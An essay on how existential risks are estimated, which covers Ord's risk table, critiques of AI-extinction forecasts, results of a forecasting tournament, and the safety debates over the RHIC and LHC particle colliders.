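For natural risks, Ord relies on humanity's record of survival. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 per cent chance of wiping us out each century, our chance of lasting that long would be about one in 500 million, so the risk is almost certainly lower. The record is less informative about smaller risks. We would have had about a one-in-seven chance of surviving this long if the risk were one in 1,000 per century, and about an 82 per cent chance if it were one in 10,000. Supporting a figure as low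 as Ord's therefore requires other evidence as well.

Ord doesn't count modern pandemics as natural, even when nobody engineered the germ, because air travel and other changes have altered how disease spreads. He also notes that the argument from survival works better for extinction than for an irreversible collapse or dystopia.

Ord has no such record for AI, so both of his figures are judgements. He puts the risk at one in five if someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work) this century, and at one in ten overall. Together, these figures imply roughly even odds that someone will develop it.

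It is also unclear what the one in ten covers. The Convergence Analysis researcher lists several possibilities, including an AI that seizes power, an AI that serves a malicious owner, and a system that destabilises nuclear strategy as a side effect of its intended use. Ord writes mostly about an AI seizing control. He also mentions a gradual handover of power and deliberate misuse, but doesn't make clear whether he counted them. If he left them out, his total should perhaps be higher.

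Ord asks readers not to treat the numbers as completely objective or precise. He says they are meant to show the right order of magnitude, and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The total would be about 6 per cent if the four large entries were all three times too high, and close to half if they were all three times too low. The Convergence Analysis researcher finds even a factor of three surprisingly confident for a subject like this, and suggests we may not even know the order of magnitude.

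### What Ord has changed since

In his 2024 talk Ord said that climate risk had fallen. The world was no longer heading for the worst emissions path that scientists had studied, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had narrowed its likely range for how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He noted that people had reduced the risk by cutting emissions, whereas the research on warming only showed that the risk had been lower all along.

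Ord thought nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had stopped funding it. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction in the level of risk.

Ord gave no new numbers, explaining that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had changed much. In a later podcast, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he still put the total at roughly one in six. Leaving a rounded number alone is sensible, but Ord kept his table unchanged after the worst pandemic in a century, a European war involving a nuclear power and the arrival of ChatGPT, so it is hard to know what would change it.

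### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the most detailed version of the reliability objection. They don't mind academics or companies forecasting extinction, but they say governments should not base policy on those forecasts, partly because citizens are entitled to a justification when the state restricts what they may do. In their view, a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

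Estimating a probability by induction requires a reference class, meaning a set of similar past events. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a spectrum from coin tosses, where past experience is an excellent guide, through car accidents to political upheavals. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20 per cent depending on which past accidents it uses, which is good enough for selling insurance. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, pointed out that even a Greek exit from the eurozone, which had no precedent, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

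Forecasters of human extinction from AI have tried similar comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That seems right, though they accept that these cases differ from Tetlock's example only in degree, with no sharp line between a poor reference class and a useless one.

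Deduction can work without past cases if we understand the mechanism. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, Sherlock Holmes can put exact odds on catching a suspect because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Asteroid impact is their one real exception among existential risks. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use nuclear test data and some physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture.

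Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach far less reliable than the asteroid model, and it does not address whether people would keep control of AGI.

The only remaining basis for Ord's estimate is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", and argue that a forecaster who offers one still needs to base it on past cases or theory, but avoids explaining that basis. We sometimes trust judgements that people can't explain. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill before she can say why, and we listen because she has seen many patients and found out what happened to them. A forecaster of extinction would need a similar track record.

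### Scoring a forecaster on rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record cannot show who is good at judging very small risks. They consider the two usual ways to score forecasts. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so she scores very badly if something she called very unlikely occurs. The Brier score is the square of the gap between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't.

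They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F reports these probabilities exactly, while G never gives a probability below 1 per cent. The true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, so only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1 per cent. On those events, F's expected advantage on the logarithmic score is of the order of 0.01. Averaged over all events, it is of the order of 0.01², or one in 10,000.

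Luck affects the scores much more than F's advantage does. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the average of N scores varies by about √(0.1/N). This variation is smaller than F's advantage only if N is at least on the order of 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million forecasts. On the Brier score, F's advantage is only on the order of 0.01³, so N must be about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a systematic overestimate of rare events from the scores.

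This is too pessimistic, because F and G forecast different events in their example, and most of the luck comes from one of them getting a more predictable set. If they forecast the same events, their scores are identical 99 times out of 100 and most of the luck cancels out. On the same assumptions, about a hundred thousand events are enough to be 95 per cent sure that F outscores G on the logarithmic score. If every event has a true probability below 1 per cent, about a thousand are enough. Cruder exaggeration is even easier to detect. Someone who gives 1 per cent to each of a thousand unrelated events expects about ten to happen, and if the true chances are one in a million, she will almost certainly see none.

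So an organiser willing to wait could find out who overestimates the probability of rare events in general. This would show who overestimates the risk of extinction from AI only if the test questions were similar enough to that risk for forecasting skill to carry over, and finding such questions raises the reference-class problem again.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring encourages high estimates. The logarithmic score infinitely penalises giving zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to estimate high. Her best strategy is to report the average of the probabilities she thinks possible. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in ten, one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, she should report about 3.4 per cent, even though her middle guess is 0.1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor think the middle guess may be closer to what we mean by her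 true belief. But a government working out expected deaths needs the average, and the higher figure misleads only if an official mistakes it for her middle guess.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most elaborate attempt to collect such judgements from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Over four stages, the participants made forecasts, explained them and tried to change one another's minds. The organisers would have had to wait decades to reward accurate forecasts for 2100, so they offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say.

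The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that the median expert saw a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. In the results that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less.

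Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This could reflect a shared cause, such as a view about how well governments cope with emergencies, or some people may simply be more inclined to expect disaster.

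Comments on the Institute's announcement give other reasons for caution. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusual.

The most worrying result came from a separate survey of the public, in which people who answered in odds ("one in X") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An Institute employee thought the format would have affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. He is probably right, but the effect on them could still be large. If answering in odds lowered the AI experts' estimates by only a factor of a hundred,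 their median would be well below the superforecasters'.

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows that the experts did better on AI. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent.

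Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. On average, individual participants were no more accurate than a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still not clearly better than extending the trend.

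Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if we trust any of the tournament's figures for AI, we should trust the superforecasters', because earlier research found that forecasting specialists do better than subject experts. The later results weaken that advice, since AI progress surprised the superforecasters more than the experts, but they don't show that the experts' 3 per cent is right. Someone can correctly predict that AI will soon solve olympiad problems without knowing whether it will kill us. The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so picking the best forecasters doesn't tell us which estimate to believe.

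Before the tournament began, the organisers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, because forecasters must wait a long time to learn whether they were right and good short-term indicators are hard to find.

### Better and worse ways to estimate

SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox collected 67 published estimates, covering 13 kinds of hazard, in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. They found that 45 per cent of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. They also rated estimation methods on how rigorous they are, how well they handle uncertainty, how easily a small research group can use them, and how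 useful they are to policymakers. The table gives their ratings for seven methods.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
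| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Structured questioning of experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the failures that could cause it, and combines their probabilities. A Bayesian network does the same for failures that influence one another. Analysts can update it as evidence comes in, but they must first give every link a probability. When evidence is scarce, those starting probabilities largely determine the answer.

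Having data doesn't remove the need for judgement either. The geophysicist Jeffrey Love compared his estimate of how often a huge solar storm recurs with another researcher's, and concluded only that the probability lay "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". A short record can also mislead. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4 per cent chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a two-in-three chance that none will hit in a century. Gordon Woo, who studies catastrophe risk, suggests counting near misses, since they also help us estimate how often an asteroid will hit.

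Beard, Rowe and Fox would like researchers to use structured questioning more. In the Delphi technique, experts give estimates with reasons, read an anonymous summary of the others' answers, and revise their own over several rounds. A skilled interviewer can also help. When David Manheim asked specialists about a natural disease that would kill a billion people, many said it couldn't happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, then had them describe such a disease. They then gave fairly consistent answers, and only one still called it impossible. This may have helped them overcome a failure of imagination, but an interviewer who can get experts to take a disaster seriously may also lead them to overestimate its likelihood.

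The ratings are the reviewers' own informal judgements, and every method gets a low mark on at least one criterion. Ord's figure for AI is one person's judgement, though he defends it at much greater length than most people do. Beard, Rowe and Fox want better estimates because they think nobody can set priorities or compare risks without numbers.

### The number a government uses anyway

Defenders of forecasting often say that refusing to state a probability only hides it. Suppose the ban on the industrial process would eliminate the danger, and the money it costs could save 80,000 lives if the government spent it on hospitals instead. With eight billion people alive, the ban would save more lives on average than the hospital spending if the chance of disaster is above one in 100,000. A minister who permits the process because she won't estimate the chance acts as she would if she thought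 it was lower than that.

This shows that her refusal isn't neutral, but not that she secretly believes in a number. She may doubt that a ban would work, since the firm could move abroad, or she may think the government has no right to impose one. Her choice reveals a probability only if she decides by expected value alone, an assumption that the moral and public-reason objections dispute. A government also needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and a figure like Ord's doesn't measure that, however good the estimate is.

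Narayanan and Kapoor themselves find it hard to avoid numbers. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she saw only a 15 per cent chance of AI doom, they remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which puts their own threshold at about one in 7,000. They also tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could know that if the forecasts are so unreliable. They could answer that comparisons are easier than absolute estimates, as we can know that seat belts save lives without knowing how likely a crash is. But we know this about seat belts from a great many crashes, and there is no similar record for existential risk.

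### Disagreement and the nontrivial probability gambit

Wide disagreement among forecasters is also a poor reason to treat a risk as zero. If you think there is a one-in-ten chance that the median AI expert in the tournament is right, and no risk otherwise, your estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is 0.3 per cent, or 24 million expected deaths among people alive today.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell uses the same reasoning in his reply to Thorstad. He says that a 1 per cent chance of a time of perils is enough, and that a critic must show the hypothesis to be vanishingly unlikely, not just improbable.

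In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post from December 2025, Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" and objects that it gives a claim a respectable probability without new evidence. Anyone can invent other claims with huge stakes, such as his "time of carols", in which everyone in the future must listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless incompatible stories about the far future, and at most one can be true, so most must have tiny probabilities. Someone who gives a favoured story a 1 per cent probability should therefore argue for that figure.

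Thorstad adds that the gambit gets weaker with each use. A longtermist may use it to defend a high estimate of present risk, then the time of perils, then an enormous future population, then fanaticism itself. If each of twelve separate claims has a 1 per cent chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 10⁻²⁴. Multiplied by that chance, the 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's cautious estimate come to far less than one expected life. His estimate of 10⁵² lives would still leave 10²⁸, but only someone willing to base decisions on a chance of 10⁻²⁴ would act on them. Thorstad notes that the philosopher Bradley Monton would ignore chances below 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the combined chance of eight claims at 1 per cent each is already lower than that.

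Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that he was explaining how expected value works, and had used 1 per cent only as an illustration. He also said that the time of carols is nowhere near as credible as the time of perils. Thorstad's published paper had called the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive, which isn't the same as showing that its probability is negligible.

He is right about both, but a government can use his argument only if it has some reason to choose 1 per cent over one in a billion. Such a reason is easier to find for extinction from AI this century than for the time of perils. The AI claim doesn't require anything to stay true for a million years, and many people who spent months on the question gave it a probability well above zero. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these people were mostly guessing, the one-in-ten chance that the median expert is right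 is also a guess. The calculation shows that we have no grounds for assuming the probability is zero, but it doesn't establish that it is 0.3 per cent.

### Rankings, ranges and imprecise probabilities

Perhaps a government doesn't need a precise figure. Ord offered his table as a guide to orders of magnitude, and if it ranks the risks roughly correctly, officials could use it to decide which to examine first.

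The ranking of the risks is also disputed. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave nuclear war a 0.074 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100 and engineered pathogens 0.01 per cent, which makes nuclear war about seven times as dangerous. Ord also counts collapses from which humanity could never recover, but including these should, if anything, move nuclear war up his ranking. Ord and the superforecasters both put AI above the other two risks, which may be enough for someone dividing up a research budget. But a government can't use a ranking to decide how much to spend in total, or whether the top risk justifies a ban.

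Ranges carry more information, and one way to reason with them is to use imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief by all the numbers that the evidence leaves open. Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, whose work Beard, Rowe and Fox discuss, suggest a way to build them from separate pieces of evidence. For example, our ability to adapt to environmental change might support a 30 per cent probability that humanity survives the next thousand years and a 10 per cent probability that it doesn't. The other 60 per cent goes to neither outcome, because this evidence doesn't settle the question. On a natural reading, the probability of survival lies between 30 and 90 per cent, and further evidence may narrow this range.

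A single probability does not show how well supported it is. Someone could give a 50 per cent chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to a war she knows nothing about, though the estimate for the coin has much better support. The IPCC already makes a similar distinction by reporting how likely an outcome is separately from how confident it is in that judgement.

It is hard to decide what to do with a range of probabilities. Suppose the evidence about the industrial process leaves open any chance of disaster from one in a million to one in 1,000. A ban would then save between 8,000 and eight million expected lives, but the money spent on it could save 80,000 lives elsewhere. A monitoring system that costs as much as saving 800 lives, and would prevent the disaster just as reliably, is worth having at every point in the range. The ban is worth having only if the probability is above one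 in 100,000.

On one common rule, a government should choose one option over another if it does better at every probability in the range, and may choose either if neither does. By this rule it should choose monitoring over doing nothing, but if monitoring isn't available, it may either ban the process or permit it. A more cautious rule judges each option by the probability in the range that makes it look worst. Permitting the process could then mean eight million expected deaths and banning it would mean 80,000, so the government would ban it. But the policy would then depend on the most alarming estimate, and anyone who could get a higher figure into the range could change the policy. Averaging over the range avoids this but goes back to a single number. The ends of the range also need defending, since evidence too weak to show whether the risk is one in 10,000 is unlikely to show that it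 is at most one in 1,000.

Imprecise probabilities are still an improvement, because they show which decisions depend on the disputed number. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position when they recommend policies that work across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. In the example, they would accept the monitoring only if it also had an ordinary benefit, such as catching leaks that make workers ill. The reader who questioned their advice on restrictions asked why policies shouldn't also have to do well if the risk is high.

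Ord draws a different conclusion from uncertainty. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, he gave 2038 as his median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world, but said he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. He thinks governments should hedge against the early dates while building institutions that may take many years, and that broad uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to plan around whichever date is most convenient. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with much of this where hedging imposes little burden. They would disagree with him over a ban, because they would treat the low end of the range as enough to block it, while he would have the government prepare for the high end.

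## The particle colliders and the chance of destroying the Earth

Particle physicists have faced a similar decision with much better science. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. The physicists had a reference class for judging the risk, because similar collisions have happened in nature for billions of years.

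The alarm seems to have started on the letters page of *Scientific American*, where reader Walter Wagner asked about black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that accelerators could not make them, but he mentioned another hypothetical danger and compared it to "ice-9", a science-fiction substance that freezes an ocean on contact. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), he called such a disaster "not plausible", but journalists still besieged the Brookhaven laboratory with questions. Its director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to report on the danger.

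They considered three catastrophes. A collision might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter rich in strange quarks, which could convert each nucleus it met until the whole Earth was strange matter. It might create a tiny black hole that grew and swallowed the planet. Or, if empty space is not in its most stable state, it might trigger vacuum decay, a collapse into a more stable one that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

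### The evidence from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that constantly strike the Moon, the stars and one another, often with more energy than any accelerator can supply. If such collisions could destroy worlds, astronomers should see the damage.

Past cosmic-ray collisions put a very low limit on the chance that RHIC would cause vacuum decay. The committee's revised report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, estimates that 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first limits the chance of a disaster to about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Heavy nuclei like gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so collisions between two of them are 10¹⁰ times rarer,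 and the limit for gold is 2 × 10⁻²⁶. The committee dismissed black holes on theoretical grounds, because it calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be at most 10⁻²² of the strength needed to form one.

The risk from strangelets was harder to assess, because physicists cannot calculate their properties reliably. To be dangerous, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, last long enough in small lumps, and have a negative charge, so that it attracted nuclei. A lump would also have to form in a collision far hotter than the lump itself, which Jaffe and colleagues compared to making an ice cube in a furnace. They thought each of these conditions unlikely and considered the theory enough to rule out a disaster.

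The committee also used the Moon as a check. Iron nuclei have collided on its surface about 10²⁸ times at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator. Most strangelets made there would break up before they came to rest, so the committee cut the number to 10²², which gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on the risk over RHIC's lifetime. Counting only collisions at RHIC's own energy raises the limit to one in 100,000, and counting only those that involve gold leaves no useful limit.

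Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to close this gap. They supposed that strangelets form only at rest in the middle of a collision. On the Moon, where a moving particle hits a stationary one, such a strangelet would fly off at nearly the speed of light and shatter. At RHIC, two beams meet head-on, so it might survive. They therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars and eventually make the stars explode. Since astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, fewer than one RHIC-like collision in 10¹⁹ can produce a dangerous strangelet. For 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, this limits the chance of producing one to two in 100 million.

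This method also has a gap, because a strangelet that lasted for a second would have time to start consuming the Earth but would decay long before it could reach a star. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several other ways the limits could fail, though he noted that none of them weakens the theoretical case against strangelets.

### Kent's multiplication

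Dar and colleagues called their limit "safe and stringent". Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, disagreed. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he multiplied the limit by the six billion people then alive. Two in 100 million times six billion is 120 expected deaths. The table repeats this calculation for the limits from the Moon.

| Evidence | Highest probability it allows over ten years | Expected deaths at that probability |
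|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron at lower energies | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, iron at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, gold at lower energies | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, gold at RHIC's energy | No limit | No limit |
| Supernovae | 2 in 100 million | 120 |

Kent also found plain mistakes. Dar and colleagues had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their limit allows a risk of two in a billion each year, and at that rate the expected number of Earth-destroying disasters over 500 million years is one. The first version of the Brookhaven report had said that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

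In a note he added in 2015, Kent guessed how experts could have written this. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster. But if RHIC's risk is one in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets falls to one and the Moon's chance of surviving is 37 per cent, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk that high.

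The committee withdrew its reassuring remarks after hearing from Kent, and in the revised report it declined to say what limit would be acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven neither sought a new authorisation nor told the press that the case had changed.

Kent's figure of 120 is the highest number of expected deaths that the supernova evidence allows, and he stresses that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. He asks only whether the supernova evidence would be reassuring by itself. He thinks the government would never have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a two-in-100-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. Álvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's safety panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the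 world's population.

De Rújula's word is too strong, since governments routinely do such multiplication, but Kent's comparison does depend on the step that the moral objection disputes. Each person's risk would be two in 100 million, which Kent himself compares to an American's annual chance of dying in a shark attack. A contractualist would say that nobody has much of a complaint about that risk, but that each of 120 people facing certain death has a very strong one.

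Kent's appeal to existing policy has a similar difficulty. British guidelines for nuclear waste aimed to keep the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people below one in a million a year. A nuclear waste accident might kill about five people, so Kent infers that the risk of killing everyone should be below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or 10⁻²² if we count future generations. But we can also read the guideline as a limit on each person's risk, and a risk of two in a billion a year is well within that limit.

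Kent is more convincing about the "asteroid test", which people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed as a possible standard. The test treats an artificial risk as acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent replies that although everyone will die of something, we don't let an industry kill 10,000 people a year just because that number is small compared with natural deaths.

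### Posner and the benefits of physics

Kent's calculation omits the experiments' possible benefits. Richard Posner, an American appeals court judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that governments should apply cost-benefit analysis to risks of this kind, including those from colliders. An analyst would put a money value on the expected deaths and compare the total with the value of the research.

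Suppose she counts each expected death as a loss of $10 million. At the supernova limit, RHIC's risk costs $1.2 billion, which might be more than the research is worth. At the most favourable limit from the Moon it costs $1.2 million, and at the one-in-100,000 limit it costs $600 billion. Her answer therefore depends almost entirely on which assumptions about strangelets she accepts. Jaffe and colleagues had already objected to this kind of exercise on scientific grounds, writing that no limit is possible if one allows "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions", and that finding a gap in the evidence from the Moon does not make strangelets any more likely. A physicist can fairly tell Posner that treating the limit as an estimate will exaggerate the cost, perhaps enormously.

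The analyst still needs a number, and she can't use "zero if we are right". The benefits are no easier to estimate. Kent concedes that basic physics might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and that the chance of this could well exceed 10⁻¹⁵. Basic physics might also lead to a new weapon.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was ready to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring designed to reach much higher energies. This time people worried mostly about black holes. The Brookhaven committee had called it a "pipe dream" to expect any accelerator in the foreseeable future to come near the energies at which gravity becomes strong. But by 2001 theorists were discussing how to study black holes at accelerators, because gravity could be much stronger at short distances if space has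 extra dimensions.

The cosmic-ray argument was still available. According to a note on the LHC's safety from KIT, a university in Karlsruhe, cosmic rays have already caused as many collisions on Earth as about a million LHC experiments would. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave a more careful version in three steps. Theory predicts that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they don't, theory also suggests that they would keep any electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If they are both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than its natural lifetime, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

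Mangano later spoke at a conference in Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, as *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take a figure like that at face value. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability we want is

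P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then contributes just under one in a billion to the overall chance of disaster, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The total would be practically the same if the report's figure were 10⁻⁴⁰.

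The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield four to eight megatons and got fifteen, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. The supernova argument takes about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give about a 0.3 per cent chance of error overall.

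The collider reviews also contained an actual flaw. They treated the survival of our surroundings as evidence that collisions are safe. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that even if vacuum decay were common, anyone still alive would be in a part of the universe it had not yet reached, and would see what we see. They corrected for this and still got a reassuring limit on the risk, below 10⁻¹² a year, but RHIC had already been running for five years. Because we could not be here to observe a collider destroying us, the fact that both colliders have run safely so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

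Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should disregard forecasts of extinction because they are unreliable. In the collider case, unreliability is a reason to take a tiny probability more seriously. If experts say that a disaster is almost impossible, nearly any mistake in their reasoning will mean that the risk is higher than they say. The reverse holds if they say it is almost certain. For a figure in between, such as Ord's one in ten for AI, the effect depends on what you would believe if his reasons were wrong. If there is an even chance that they are sound, and you would put the risk at one in 1,000 without them, your estimate should be about one in 20.

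The result then depends on P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, which is the quantity we know least about. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety case has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. For the risk to be tolerable with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent, and they think it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantial argument.

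But 0.15 per cent is a high probability for the end of the world. A mistake in a proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. The Brookhaven committee's forecast about strong gravity looked much less secure within a year or so, but several other conditions would still have had to hold before black holes could hurt anyone. Suppose we ignore every published limit on strangelets and give each of the committee's four conditions a one-in-100 chance. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 10⁻⁸, and with a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw, the LHC's expected death toll is less than 0.01. Ord and colleagues could reply that a single error about how quarks behave might mean that several of the conditions hold together. That is a fair reply, but it requires an argument about quarks, which is the kind of argument the physicists had been offering.

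Some readers worried that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that when there is no plausible mechanism, refusing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to end the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel. They also recommend using several independent arguments, so that a flaw in one is less dangerous. Giddings and Mangano's three layers are a good example, provided that the layers don't share a mistake.

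### Assessors with a stake in the experiment

Brookhaven's director chose the people who reviewed the laboratory's collider. Dar and his colleagues worked in the theory division at CERN, which was planning its own heavy-ion collisions. Even Kent thanks CERN for financial support. The law professor Eric Johnson observes in *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) that every potential expert witness has a personal stake, whether a career in physics or a fear of falling into a black hole. CERN boasted that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research, so a judge would have struggled to find an expert with no connection to CERN.

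Physicists would die too if a collider destroyed the Earth, but their willingness to run it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable for everyone else. Someone whose career depends on a collider might sensibly accept a two-in-100-million chance of death to see it run, since people accept larger risks to drive to work. Most of the people who share the risk get much less out of the experiment than she does.

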